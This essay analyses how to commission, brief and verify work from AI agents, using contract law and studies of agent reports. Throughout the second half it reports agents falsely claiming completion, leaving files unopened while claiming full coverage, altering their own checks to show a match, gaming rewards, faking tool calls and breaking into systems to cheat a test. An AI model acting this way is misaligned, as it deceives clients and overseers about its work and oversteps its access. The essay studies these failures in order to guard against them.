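These limits don't change what a provider owes its client. A provider that promised a finished migration for $2,000 still owes one after its agent runs out of tokens, just as a builder who underestimates the cost of labour still owes the house. But the client benefits from knowing why the agent stopped. If it receives 9,700 records marked as unfinished, it can keep running the old database, which it might delete if it believed the job was complete.

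### Marking the must-pass requirements

Anthropic's sample rubric for a financial model of a company lists 12 criteria without ranking them. Putting the assumptions on a separate sheet counts as much as using five years of revenue data. The lack of ranking does little harm when failing a criterion only sends the agent back to work. It would do more harm in a contract that made payment depend on the rubric, because each criterion would then be an express condition of payment.

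If the client in the commission makes none of its 20 requirements a condition, it has to argue about whether 300 records are material. If it makes all 20 conditions, the provider could lose the whole $2,000 over one badly named column, and a sensible provider would charge more for that risk. A court might also resist treating every requirement as a condition, as the California court resisted the clause that made time "of the essence".

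A requirement should probably be must-pass only if the client would refuse otherwise perfect work for failing it, and if both sides can check it without much judgement. The requirement for a complete set of records meets both conditions. Some clients might refuse work that lacked "clear documentation", but deciding whether documentation is clear takes too much judgement.

The client needs both a promise ("The provider will import every record") and a condition ("The client owes the $2,000 only if every record is in the new database"). With only the condition, the client could withhold payment if records were missing, but it would have no claim for business it lost because of them.

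A must-pass requirement that is easy to measure can also distort the rest of the work. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) draws on the economists Holmström and Milgrom's finding that strong rewards for a measurable task can pull effort away from tasks that nobody can measure. A school that pays teachers by test scores, for example, may get more test preparation and less creative problem-solving. Similarly, an OpenAI system rewarded for points in a boat-racing game circled the targets that earned points without ever finishing the race. If the condition for the migration were only a total of 10,000, an agent could meet it by adding 300 blank rows, so the condition should compare the records themselves.

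### Why no brief is complete

Even a client that chose its conditions well would leave something out. Economists have long accepted that people rarely, if ever, write a complete contract, meaning one that specifies what each side must do in every possible circumstance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete but doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten.

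Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare incomplete contracts with reward functions, the rules developers use in training to score an AI system's actions. The people who write either one fail to foresee every circumstance, and thinking through unlikely ones takes time and money. A developer can't implement a reward that no known training method can teach, just as a court can't enforce a term that depends on facts nobody can verify. Sometimes the parties leave a gap deliberately, because they expect to know more later and would rather renegotiate then. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) adopts the comparison and lists similar causes, including designer error and sources of value that are hard to measure.

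Human workers cope with incomplete contracts because they know that other rules apply too. Suppose someone earns a fee for each box she carries across a room, and a vase stands in her path. Her contract does not mention vases, but she walks around it because she knows that if she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose the job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase. A longer list of rules would not fully solve this, because breaking the vase may be the right choice if the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients and time is short. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems to be able to consult outside norms, as people do, instead of carrying a fixed set.

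The comparison fits a reward function better than it fits a written brief. Today's agents run on language models, which have learned from a vast amount of human writing and can often guess what a client would have wanted. Nobody needs to tell the migration agent not to email all 10,000 customers. Briefs are still incomplete for the same reasons, but a gap is less dangerous if the agent fills it sensibly.

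### How well language models fill the gaps

Courts also fill gaps in contracts. Under section 204 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a court can supply a reasonable term when the parties have left out one that is essential to determining their rights. Many scholars assume that the rest of the contract is weak evidence of what the missing term would have been, and that judges therefore rely on policy. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) tested this assumption.

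Researchers hid a clause in each of three real contracts and described a dispute that the clause would have settled. In one dispute, a manufacturer had made 110,000 extra bottles because its customer forecast a need for them, and the customer then refused to take them. Readers had to predict, from four possible answers, whether the hidden clause made the customer pay. Across the three contracts, 465 members of the public chose correctly 55 percent of the time, and 48 lawyers and judges did so 59 percent of the time. Six language models averaged 88 percent. The models scored 87 percent on another 119 contracts, mostly from 2026.

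Much of this success came from knowing what contracts usually contain. When Arbel and Hoffman gave the models only the titles of the three contracts, the models still scored 68 percent. Among the 119, the models recovered 93.6 percent of the clauses that followed normal market practice or the legal default, but only 59.8 percent of those that departed from it. A model sorted the clauses into these two groups, so Arbel and Hoffman treat the split as suggestive. All six models failed on a licence that let the customer sublicense its rights to anyone without asking.

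When a brief leaves a gap, an agent may fill it with what most clients would want. For example, if a library won't install, the agent may switch to an equivalent and carry on, as many programmers would, assuming that the client would approve. A client that wants the agent to ask first should say so in the brief, because that is a less usual request.

Some gaps have no right answer for a model to find. Arbel and Hoffman distinguish silence that hides a disagreement from silence about something the parties agreed on but didn't bother to write down, or never considered. If the client and the provider had argued about who would pay to repair corrupt records, then signed without settling it, a model's prediction of the missing term would favor one side without reflecting anything they had agreed. For other gaps, Arbel and Hoffman suggest that the parties name in advance a model whose reading will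 carry weight in a dispute.

### Long briefs and short ones

A long brief takes time to write, and its instructions are more likely to contradict each other. In Managed Agents, a rubric that contradicts the description can end the job with the result "failed". Codex and Claude Code both limit a goal to 4,000 characters. OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI* tells users with longer instructions to put them in a file and refer to that file in the goal.

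A short brief can postpone work that the client will still have to do. Arbel and Hoffman cite work by Scott and Triantis, who found that vague standards are cheap to draft but expensive to enforce. "Clean the data" saves the client an hour of writing but may lead to a week of argument about whether "St." and "Street" should match. It also gives a grader little basis for judging the result, and Anthropic warns that vague criteria make evaluations noisy.

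Contract law has default rules that apply unless the parties write something else, which keeps contracts short. A client can likewise keep its usual requirements in a standing file, such as the AGENTS.md file that Codex can create to hold lasting instructions for a code repository. Each new brief then needs to cover only what is specific to the job.

The vendors clearly believe that better criteria produce better work, but their guides give examples, not measurements. OpenAI's *Codex-maxxing for long-running work* contrasts a weak goal, "Implement the plan in this Markdown file", with a strong one that asks Codex to port a library, keep its public interface compatible and pass the original tests. The second is easier to grade, but OpenAI doesn't report how much better Codex performs with it. Anthropic also gives no figures for its claim that a rubric drawn from a good example often gets better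 results than one written from scratch.

Arbel and Hoffman measured something narrower, whether more text helps a model work out what the parties wanted. In an initial set of 60 agreements, models picked the right side in a dispute 76 percent of the time from a description of the dispute alone, and 82 percent when they also had the contract. In a later set of 145, the contract raised accuracy from 26 to 49 percent on the disputes that models mostly got wrong without it. This is a large gain, though 49 percent on a yes-or-no question is no better than tossing a coin. The results concern predicting contract terms, not doing a job well, but they suggest that a client's instructions should focus on what an outsider would guess wrongly.

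### The order, before and after

The relevant part of the original order read:

> Move our 10,000 customer records to the new database. Write the import script with Library A. Deliver the script, the cleaned data and a report on the migration. The price is $2,000.

A better version would keep the other 18 requirements and replace this passage with the following:

> 1. The provider will import every customer record. The client owes the $2,000 only if the attached comparison script finds every customer number from the old database in the new one and confirms that every field matches the cleaned data. The client may agree in writing to leave out particular records.
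> 2. The provider will write the import script with Library A. It may use another library only if the client approves it in writing first. The request must give the reason, the other library's licence and any effect on maintenance.
> 3. The agent must stop and ask if it cannot use Library A, if it cannot import a record without guessing or discarding data, or if two requirements conflict. It will group its questions and may continue work that does not depend on the answers. The client's silence does not count as approval.
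> 4. If work stops before the provider has met clause 1, the provider will hand over what exists, marked "partial", with a list of missing records and unmet requirements. This handover is not a tender of the finished job.
> 5. The provider will not change the old database or the comparison script.
> 6. Only clause 1 is a condition of payment. Everything else in this order is an ordinary promise.

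Clause 1 allows for exceptions because cleaning a customer list often means merging duplicates. If 40 of the 300 missing records were duplicates, the provider could ask the client to excuse them, but only before delivery.

Clause 2 borrows the procedure for substitutes from George Kent's building specifications, so the two sides discuss whether another library is equivalent before the agent builds anything with it. If the provider skips this step, clause 6 lets the client claim for breach but not withhold the whole price.

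Clause 3 has to override the persistence that vendors build into their products. Under the prompt that 60ke quotes, Codex must not declare itself blocked until the same obstacle has lasted for at least three consecutive turns. That rule helps when a server is briefly unavailable, but when Library A won't install, it gives the agent extra turns to find a way around the requirement. The clause therefore names the obstacles the agent should ask about. The number of questions an agent asks is not a reliable sign that it is being careful. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that an advanced system with goals of its own could ask often about harmless choices and proceed without asking on the ones that matter.

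Clause 4 gives the provider an agreed way to hand over incomplete work, so the provider has less temptation to disguise it as complete. The clause doesn't set a price for partial work, but the parties could add one.

These clauses bind the provider, which still has to turn them into a goal for its agent:

> Import every customer record with Library A. The job is done when the comparison script, run after the last import, reports 0 missing and 0 mismatched, and you have shown its full output. Do not edit that script or the old database. If Library A will not install or a record will not import, stop and ask. If the job is not done after 20 turns, stop, list whatever is missing, and do not report the job as complete.

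With this goal, the comparison script would have reported 300 missing records. The second model in Claude Code would have received that figure, and a quality gate in Hermes would have failed. Codex, which judges its own work, would have had to ignore a number it had just printed. The client would have heard about the library in time to choose between approving the substitute and helping to install the original.

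An agent might still swap the library without asking, or the provider might leave Library A out of the goal when it shortens the order to fit 4,000 characters. Either way, the provider would breach clause 2, because it made its promise to the client in the order, not in the text it gave its agent.

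## Checking the agent's report that the work is complete

In the original commission, the agent stopped and reported that it had verified everything, but 300 records were missing from the new database. Completing the work, stopping and reporting completion are separate events, and any of them can happen without the others. In contract terms, the agent's report is at most a tender, meaning an offer of the work for the client to inspect. It doesn't prove that the work is complete.

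### Finished, stopped and reported

Lyu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recorded the three events separately in *CodeActionBench*. They tested nine combinations of a model and a harness (the scaffolding around the model) on 25 tasks for a simulated two-armed robot, such as stacking objects, with three attempts at each task. An agent could end an attempt by calling a function named "done" and stating whether it had succeeded. A hidden program checked the result, and the agent never saw the verdict.

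OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, running in Codex, failed 20 of its 75 attempts. It reported failure in 14, reported success in three, and reached a limit on its time or tool use before reporting anything in the other three. Claude Opus 5, running in the researchers' own harness, failed 38 attempts. It reported failure in 14, reported success in 13, and gave no report in 11. Opus also completed some tasks but hit a limit before it could report them, so a missing report did not always mean that the task had failed.

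Software that relies on an agent's reports can also stop good work too early. In one experiment in *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), the software let a job continue only if the agent printed the right progress markers. Missing markers ended 22.7 percent of the runs, while premature claims of completion ended 1.6 percent.

The false completion rate is the share of failed jobs that the agent reports as done. On the robot tasks, it was 15 percent for Astra (3 of 20) and 34 percent for Opus (13 of 38). Studies often use a different denominator, which can change the figure a lot. If we leave out the failed attempts that ended without a report, the rate for Opus rises to 48 percent, and if we divide by all 75 attempts, it falls to 17 percent. A client who has just received a completion report needs a different figure, the share of success claims that are false. This was 27 percent for Opus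 and 5 percent for Astra, partly because Astra failed less often.

### How often agents report failed work as done

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compares what agents said at the end of a job with the data they were supposed to have changed. Most of the evidence came from tau2-bench, a test in which agents handle simulated customer-service requests for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. In one example of what Advani calls false success, an agent told a customer it had processed a $686 refund, but the database had no record of it.

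Eight models failed 1,730 of 9,876 conversations. Advani sorted the failures by the wording of the agent's last message, and a manual check of 200 labels confirmed 91.5 percent of them. The agents claimed success in 36 percent of the failures, admitted the problem or handed the customer over in 44 percent, and left the outcome unclear in the rest. The share of failures claimed as successes ranged from 13 percent for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for a Qwen model trained to reason at length. In its reasoning, the Qwen model tended to argue that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. Because the agents usually succeeded, only about 6 percent of all conversations ended with a false claim of success.

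The rate was almost half in the airline and retail tasks but only 3 percent in the telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Perhaps agents make fewer false claims when someone else can see what happened. Advani treats this as a hypothesis because only one domain in the test allowed such a check, and it produced only 15 false successes.

On AppWorld, a test that uses personal apps such as email and payments, agents reported success in 75.8 percent of 1,879 failed runs. That figure needs some caution because the models date from the time of GPT-4o and Advani excluded 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped without recording a status. Counting those runs as failures would have lowered the rate.

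Kimi K3, a newer model, has the same problem. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reviewed the 45 tasks it failed in the openJuiwen harness on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line jobs. The agent wrote a final report on 35 of those tasks, and each time it claimed to have verified every requirement. That is a false completion rate of 78 percent, though for only one model in one harness.

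An agent can also misreport how it did the work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review collections of files, for example to audit the security of a billing service. Every collection was small enough for the model to take in at once, and the researchers counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. The agents still left at least one file unopened in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs. In 52.8 percent of these incomplete reviews, they explicitly claimed to have covered everything, and in another 27.5 percent they did not mention the gap.

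Smyth and colleagues call both groups misleading, for a total of 80.4 percent. Counting both matters most for Grok 4.6, which claimed full coverage in only 10 percent of its incomplete reviews but left the gap unmentioned in 66 percent. A study that counted only explicit claims would make it look honest.

The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58 percent of the defects, compared with 32 percent for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted an incomplete review did worst, missing 77 percent, but their users knew that someone needed to look again.

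Smyth and colleagues made these tasks demanding after finding that simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates probably overstate how often it happens in easier jobs. But it has also happened outside the laboratory. In *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, Nolan (2026) relays computer scientist Stuart Russell's account of a user who gave Claude Code 80 files to check and correct. Claude Code reported that all 80 were done, but it had opened only 11.

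In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports that agents had given to real developers during everyday programming. They found that 37 percent contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or did not support. That figure is not the rate at which agents falsely claimed to have finished, because the 435 include reports on successful jobs and a single wrong number was enough for a report to count.

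For *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 16,118 occasions on which developers objected to something a coding agent had done. In 23 percent of them, the agent had misreported its own work. That share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, although problems as a whole became less frequent. The data exclude false reports that no developer noticed.

### When the agent admits a problem

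An agent's admission of failure is more reliable than its claim of success. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build or improve other agents from written requirements. The builders could test their work on a few sample cases before the researchers tested it on hidden ones. The researchers also compared 61 of the builders' final reports with the builders' own records. The records contradicted nine reports that claimed completion and none that admitted partial failure.

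The robot tasks show a similar pattern. In the three configurations that Lyu and colleagues describe in most detail, the agents were wrong in 2 of their 42 reports of failure and 27 of their 147 reports of success. A client can therefore usually accept a report of failure and spend its time checking reports of success.

A report can also match the record without showing whether the work is good. Only nine of the 61 reports contradicted the record, yet the agents that the builders created from scratch averaged 11 out of 100 on the hidden cases. Eleven of these agents scored at least 90 on the sample cases but averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones. A builder could have truthfully reported that its agent passed the samples, and the client would have learned almost nothing about whether it met the rest of the requirement.

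### Asking another model to check

Advani also tested whether language models could detect false success by reading the record of a job. Each judge's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best of five judge models scored 0.64 on tau2-bench. Giving it the full task specification did not help.

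The judges seem to have relied on tone. They readily marked down agents that admitted failure and gave more credit to agents that ended with confident language, regardless of what had happened. On AppWorld, where they saw only a list of actions, they tended to credit long lists, even when the agent had read data but changed nothing.

A simple program trained on word patterns did much better than the judges. When each method could send 10 percent of the tau2-bench conversations to a human reviewer, the program caught 72 percent of the false successes, compared with 13 percent for the best judge. But half of the program's warnings were false alarms, and it would need new examples before it could be used in another line of business.

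Yang and colleagues got more encouraging results with a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. They used it to build a detector that compares each claim in a report with the agent's records. The detector found 87 percent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 percent of its warnings were correct. When they gave the same model the same records and simply asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims, it found 60 percent. The two studies' tests differ too much to show how much of the improvement over Advani's judges comes from the newer model. But Yang and colleagues' own comparison suggests that a judge should match each claim to a piece of evidence rather than form a general impression of whether the job went well.

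### Where false claims come from

Many false claims of completion begin with a check that the agent wrote for itself. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) formalizes the case in which an agent writes both a program and its tests from its own reading of the specification, then revises the program until the tests pass. If that reading differs from the written specification, the program can pass every test and still fail to meet the specification.

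Suppose the migration agent took "customer records" to mean active customers. Its script would skip 300 dormant accounts. Its test would also count only active customers, so it would show that all 9,700 had migrated, and running it again would not reveal the mistake. *VerifierBench* (2026) calls a similar pattern "confirmatory self-testing", in which an agent tests its work only on examples that fit an assumption it has already made.

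Passing its own tests is weak evidence that an agent has finished the job. In *FeatureArc* (2026), coding agents added features to software in stages. When the agent's own tests passed at the end of a stage, the code also passed the hidden tests only 52.7 percent of the time. Among attempts at the same stage, the hidden pass rate was 52.9 percent when the agent's tests had passed and 47.9 percent when they had failed. Of 239 failures in which the agent had started from sound code and its tests had covered every criterion, more than half came from wrong logic or a misread specification.

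Li and colleagues describe an agent that changed its check instead of fixing the remaining errors. Kimi K3 had to design a simulated game console whose picture matched a reference image exactly, but it couldn't see the reference, so it built its own model for comparison. Its repairs removed most of the errors, but it then compared frame 60 of its model with frame 40 of the console's output, found no differences and reported a perfect match. When the harness prompted it to check every requirement again, it spent seven more turns using the same faulty comparison. The grader found 123 wrong pixels out of 61,440.

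Tests written by other people can miss the problem too. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) includes 184 failures in which a coding agent's last test run passed and the agent claimed success. In about half of them, the agent's last run was of the project's existing test suite, not tests it had written for the task.

In other false claims, the agent treats an intermediate result as proof of the final one. Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims that agents had retracted after users challenged them, and found this error in 56. One agent rebuilt a plug-in for a coding tool and tested it with a stand-in for the real tool. The plug-in started in 19 milliseconds, so the agent assured the user that it would start normally, but it froze when the user tried it. Similarly, the migration agent might see its import script finish without an error and conclude that every record had arrived.

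Some software lets an agent finish only by reporting success. Two of the four agent designs in the AppWorld data always recorded "success" on finishing, whatever had happened, so Advani left them out. A provider whose system closes jobs only when the agent marks them "complete" will get equally meaningless reports. The robot benchmark's "done" function avoids this by letting the agent end an attempt and report failure.

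Training may also contribute. If the people or programs that score a model's work can't distinguish a finished job from a convincing account of one, training will reward a convincing report even when the job isn't finished. Smyth and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it. They note that OpenAI blamed such scoring for false claims by its earlier o3 model, and responded by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still misled the user in 94 percent of their incomplete file reviews.

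Nobody has measured how often agents falsely report that commissioned work is complete, when the provider has its own reasons to check the report before sending it to the client. It is also unclear how many false reports better training could prevent, or whether agents would make fewer of them if they knew the client could check the result.

### Honest slips and concealed defects

Under contract law, courts treat a builder who makes an honest mistake more leniently than one who departs from the contract on purpose. An agent can't testify about what it intended, but it usually leaves a detailed log. Instead of judging wilfulness, a practical substitute is to check what the agent had already seen when it wrote its completion report. Smyth and colleagues define overclaiming in much this way, by comparing the final response with evidence the agent already had, without inferring intent.

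The migration log could point to an honest mistake, carelessness or concealment. If the agent misread "customer records" and no error appeared, its claim to have verified everything was an honest mistake. If the database printed "300 rows rejected" and the agent assumed without checking that these were duplicates, it was careless with evidence it had seen. Li and colleagues found this kind of carelessness in three of their 35 false reports. Each time, the agent noticed a discrepancy and blamed something outside its work, such as a fault in its test, and the grader later failed the item the agent had dismissed. The case for concealment is strongest if the agent wrote in its notes that the rows were missing but reported that all the records had arrived.

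*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* reports that in at least 43 of 300 failures, the agent's own checks had already listed by name a test that it went on to fail in grading, and the agent had last described that test as failing. This count doesn't measure concealment, because some of these agents may have told the user.

It seems reasonable to treat a defect as concealed if it appears in the agent's log but the agent omits or denies it in the completion report. This doesn't mean that the provider acted wilfully, since its staff may never have read the log. But the provider chose to pass on a statement that it could easily have checked. It therefore shouldn't be able to claim an innocent mistake, and it should pay for any harm the client suffers by relying on the report, for example if the client deletes its old database. Forfeiting the whole price would still be too harsh for a concealed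 defect as minor as a misspelt column name. A court might not adopt this rule, so the parties should write it into the contract.

Yang and colleagues recommend that evaluators score the report separately from the work, so that an agent loses fewer points for a gap it discloses than for one it conceals. They warn against rewarding only the absence of false claims, because an agent could then score well by saying almost nothing.

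This approach depends on a log that the agent can't alter. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models. METR examined an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems while trying to cheat on a test. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

An agent could also hold back effort without leaving a visible defect in the log. Someone would have to compare its work across many similar jobs to notice, which a client with a single migration can't do. Developers, and providers that run many jobs, are better placed to look for this kind of concealment.

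### A report that includes its evidence

Yang and colleagues recommend that when an agent reports that it has finished, it name the exact file or version it means, the conditions under which it checked the work, the record that supports the claim, and anything that remains unverified. For example, the agent that tested the plug-in could have reported that the plug-in started successfully with the stand-in but had not yet been tried with the real tool. Yang and colleagues have not tested whether such reports lead people to make better decisions, but the reports would at least show readers what to check.

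Before the provider in the commission forwards the agent's claim that it verified everything, it could take these steps:

1. Replace the claim with a separate entry for each of the 20 requirements, marked "met", "not met" or "not checked".
2. For each requirement marked "met", attach the check's full output, the time it ran and the version of the file it tested, all taken from a log that the agent cannot edit.
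3. Ask whether that output establishes the requirement or only a step towards it.
4. Take the expected result from the order or the old database, never from the agent's own script.
5. Search the log for errors, skipped rows and substitutions, and disclose any that affect the deliverable.
6. Have a person or a separate program rerun the checks that matter most.

The fourth step would have exposed the missing records even if the agent had misread the order, because the old database contains 10,000 customers under any reading. The fifth would have found the library. The completion report might then have read:

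> The customer records requirement is not met. The old database has 10,000 customer numbers and the new one has 9,700, both counted after the last import. The 300 missing numbers are attached. We do not yet know why they are missing, so we ask that you keep the old database. The import library requirement is also not met. Library A failed to install (error message attached), and the script uses Library B, which the client has not approved. Of the other requirements, 16 are met, with evidence attached, and two have not been checked: restoring the new database from a backup, and opening the migration report in the client's older software.

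The delivered work meets the two unchecked requirements, but the provider doesn't know that yet and shouldn't claim it. The client can check both in a few minutes or ask the provider to.

A report with twenty entries takes time to read, so the client should start with the entries that affect payment or a step that can't be undone, such as deleting the old database. A detector like the one Yang and colleagues built could check the rest before the handover, though theirs missed about one unfaithful claim in eight.

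## Deciding who judges the deliverable and by what standard

Even if a completion report gives evidence for every requirement, the client and provider may honestly disagree about whether some were met, such as a requirement that the migration report be clear. The client also saves money if that report is unclear. The order can specify in advance who decides. The main legal options are an outside certifier, the client, and a reasonable person in the client's position, whose view a court has to work out.

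### Certifiers, personal taste and the reasonable person

Building contracts often make payment depend on a certificate from an architect or engineer. American courts usually hold both sides to the certifier's honest decision, even if others disagree. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* gives the example of an architect who refuses to certify $20,000 of repairs and explains why. Other experts consider the repairs satisfactory, but the builder has no claim unless the architect failed to inspect the work properly or made a gross mistake about the facts. In *Kihlberg v. United States* (1878), a contract paid a haulier by distance and let an army quartermaster fix the distances. The usual road was longer than the quartermaster's figures, but the Supreme Court enforced them because nothing showed fraud or bad faith.

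The owner normally chooses and pays the architect who certifies the builder's work, so the architect may not seem neutral. English law addresses this with a duty of fairness. In *Sutcliffe v Thackrah* (1974), the House of Lords expected a certifying architect to act fairly between owner and builder, and let the owner sue the architect for carelessly certifying defective work.

A client that judges the work itself has a stronger reason to be dissatisfied, because it then avoids paying. When a contract makes payment depend on the client's satisfaction, Section 228 of the Restatement says courts should prefer to read it as requiring only that a reasonable person in the client's position would be satisfied, if that is practicable to determine. For example, a factory owner who refuses to pay for a new heating system, saying only that he doesn't approve of it, has to pay if experts find nothing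 wrong with it. This preference applies to unclear wording, so the parties can still make the client's honest opinion the test if they say so plainly.

*Contracts* (2024), a Massachusetts jury instruction, similarly applies the reasonable-person test "unless the contract specifies otherwise", and adds that an owner who reserves the right to approve building work must approve or refuse it reasonably. It quotes a 1984 decision, *Smith v. Allmon*, which justifies an objective test on the ground that the party declaring dissatisfaction is self-interested. It also quotes *Rooney v. Weeks* (1935), where the court distinguished contracts involving "fancy, taste, sensibility or opinion" from those about mechanical fitness.

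In matters of taste, there may be no reasonable answer. In *Gibson v. Cranage* (1878), a Michigan artist made an enlarged portrait of a man's dead daughter from a photograph, on terms that the man need not pay unless he was perfectly satisfied. He wasn't, and he refused to look at a retouched version. The court accepted that the picture might be excellent, but held that only the father could decide whether it satisfied him. His dissatisfaction had to be real, though, and a client that rejects a logo because it has found a cheaper designer doesn't meet that test.

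Courts consider the purpose of the work as well as the wording of the contract. *Morin Building Products v. Baystone Construction* (1983) concerned aluminium walls for a General Motors factory. The contract left acceptability "strictly with the Owner" and mentioned artistic effect. General Motors rejected the walls because their finish looked uneven in bright sunlight from an acute angle. The federal appeals court still asked whether a reasonable owner would have been satisfied. It ruled for the supplier because it doubted that the parties had meant to let a factory owner refuse ordinary siding on an aesthetic whim.

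A customer database is much more like the factory than the portrait. If the order had said only "to the client's satisfaction," a court would probably ask whether a reasonable firm that needed those records would have been satisfied. The answer could well be no, but the client would have to point to the missing records rather than to a general feeling of disappointment.

### Tests and the people who maintain the code

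Automated tests, which never came up in the building cases, often grade agents' work. If both sides agree in advance that a test decides, it works rather like a certifier with no discretion. It has no stake in the outcome and gives the same result every time, but it checks only what its writer thought of.

An experiment from March 2026 measured how far test results differ from the judgments of the people who would have to maintain the code. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software, in which an agent succeeds if its code change passes a set of tests. The researchers recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, from three of the projects: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 of the problems. Most of the changes had passed the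 tests, but 31 had failed. They came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each change, the maintainers said whether they would merge it or ask for revisions, and why. They weren't told whether a person or a model had written it.

Reviewers can be too strict, so the researchers also slipped in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only about 68 percent of them. To correct for this, the researchers divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 percent, so a model with 34 percent of its changes accepted would score 50. The models' scores from the maintainers averaged about 35 percentage points below their scores from the tests before this correction, and about 24 points below after it. Even allowing for the reviewers' strictness, roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

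The reasons for rejection affect whether such work should count as finished. Some changes were merely verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which a court might treat as minor. Others broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the reported problem at all, despite passing. The review was generous because the maintainers ignored missing tests, which they would normally require. It was also artificial, since they could not run the project's usual automated checks and had to trust that the change had passed.

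The researchers did not conclude that the agents were incapable of mergeable work. Each agent had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise after feedback, and better instructions might have fixed many of the style problems. The models are also more than a year old. Even so, passing the tests is not enough to show that a job is finished, because a client that pays when the tests pass is paying for the change as it stands, before any reviewer has asked for a revision.

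The 68 percent figure is just as relevant to contracts. The maintainers rejected about a third of the changes their own projects had once accepted, so a provider paid only if one maintainer approves could lose payment for work that another maintainer, or the same one on a different day, would have merged. The reasonable-person test is meant to reduce that risk.

### Tests that reject good work

In the same experiment, maintainers looked at the 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems. The tests had rejected a valid solution for only one of the problems. However, people had already screened the tests in SWE-bench Verified to remove those that would reject valid fixes, and many test suites have not been screened this way.

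OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audits SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-Bench that OpenAI had recommended. An automated filter flagged 286 of its 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI investigators then examined the code behind each flagged task, and a researcher made the final judgment, finding 200 tasks broken. Five experienced software engineers also reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken, and it has withdrawn its recommendation.

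Some tests required implementation details that the task description never mentioned, so they failed code that did everything asked. Some descriptions omitted a requirement that the hidden tests enforced and that no agent could reasonably have inferred. A few descriptions pointed towards the wrong behaviour. Other tests checked too little and would pass an incomplete fix. Such tests were the engineers' most common complaint for 9.4 percent of the benchmark, more than twice the share that the AI investigators reported.

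The best model had passed 80.3 percent of the tasks and failed about 144. If the engineers were right about 249 broken tasks, the model must have passed at least 100 of them. Its score therefore includes passes that may mean little and failures that the broken tasks may have caused, and the two kinds of error don't cancel out.

A client that grades by a hidden, over-strict test adds terms to the contract after the provider has agreed to it. Suppose the comparison script in the commission reported a mismatch whenever the new database stored a telephone number without spaces, although neither the order nor the cleaned data specified spacing. The provider would then fail the test despite having kept its promise. The rule for human certifiers suggests a sensible exception, that a test's result should not bind anyone if it rests on a gross mistake about what the order requires. This exception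 should protect the client too. If a script compared only the first 9,700 records and reported a perfect result, the client shouldn't have to pay on that basis.

### What a reasonable client would accept

The Remote Labor Index is the closest thing AI research has to the reasonable-person test. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built this benchmark from 240 freelance projects. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe buying past work, mostly from freelancers on the platform Upwork. Each project comes with the brief, the input files and a professional's deliverable. The projects include architectural plans, product animations, music and data analysis. The professionals took 28.9 hours on average, and half of the projects had cost $200 or less.

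Three evaluators judge each deliverable separately, and the majority decides. Each evaluator reads the brief, compares the agent's deliverable with the human professional's, and gives one of three grades: the agent's work falls short, so that "a reasonable client" would not accept it as the commissioned work; it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's did; or it does so and is also better overall. The last two grades count as successes, and the automation rate is the share of all projects that succeed.

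Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics but dropped them because a design could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards. Judging the deliverable as a whole avoids this problem but makes the verdict harder to check. Evaluators have to write down their reasons, which makes checking easier.

Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4 percent of the time. This is weak evidence that the evaluators' judgments are reliable, because nearly everything failed at that stage. Two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5 percent of the projects would agree about 95 percent of the time. A different exercise, in which evaluators compared two agents' deliverables and could call a tie, better shows how they handle closer calls. They agreed in 56.9 percent of cases, compared with 33 percent expected from guessing, and directly contradicted each other in only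 5.9 percent. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement on the main measure to fall as agents' work becomes more complex.

The evaluators spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each deliverable. In that time they could notice that a video lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes, which was one of the failures they recorded. They would probably not have found 300 missing customers unless someone had thought to count them.

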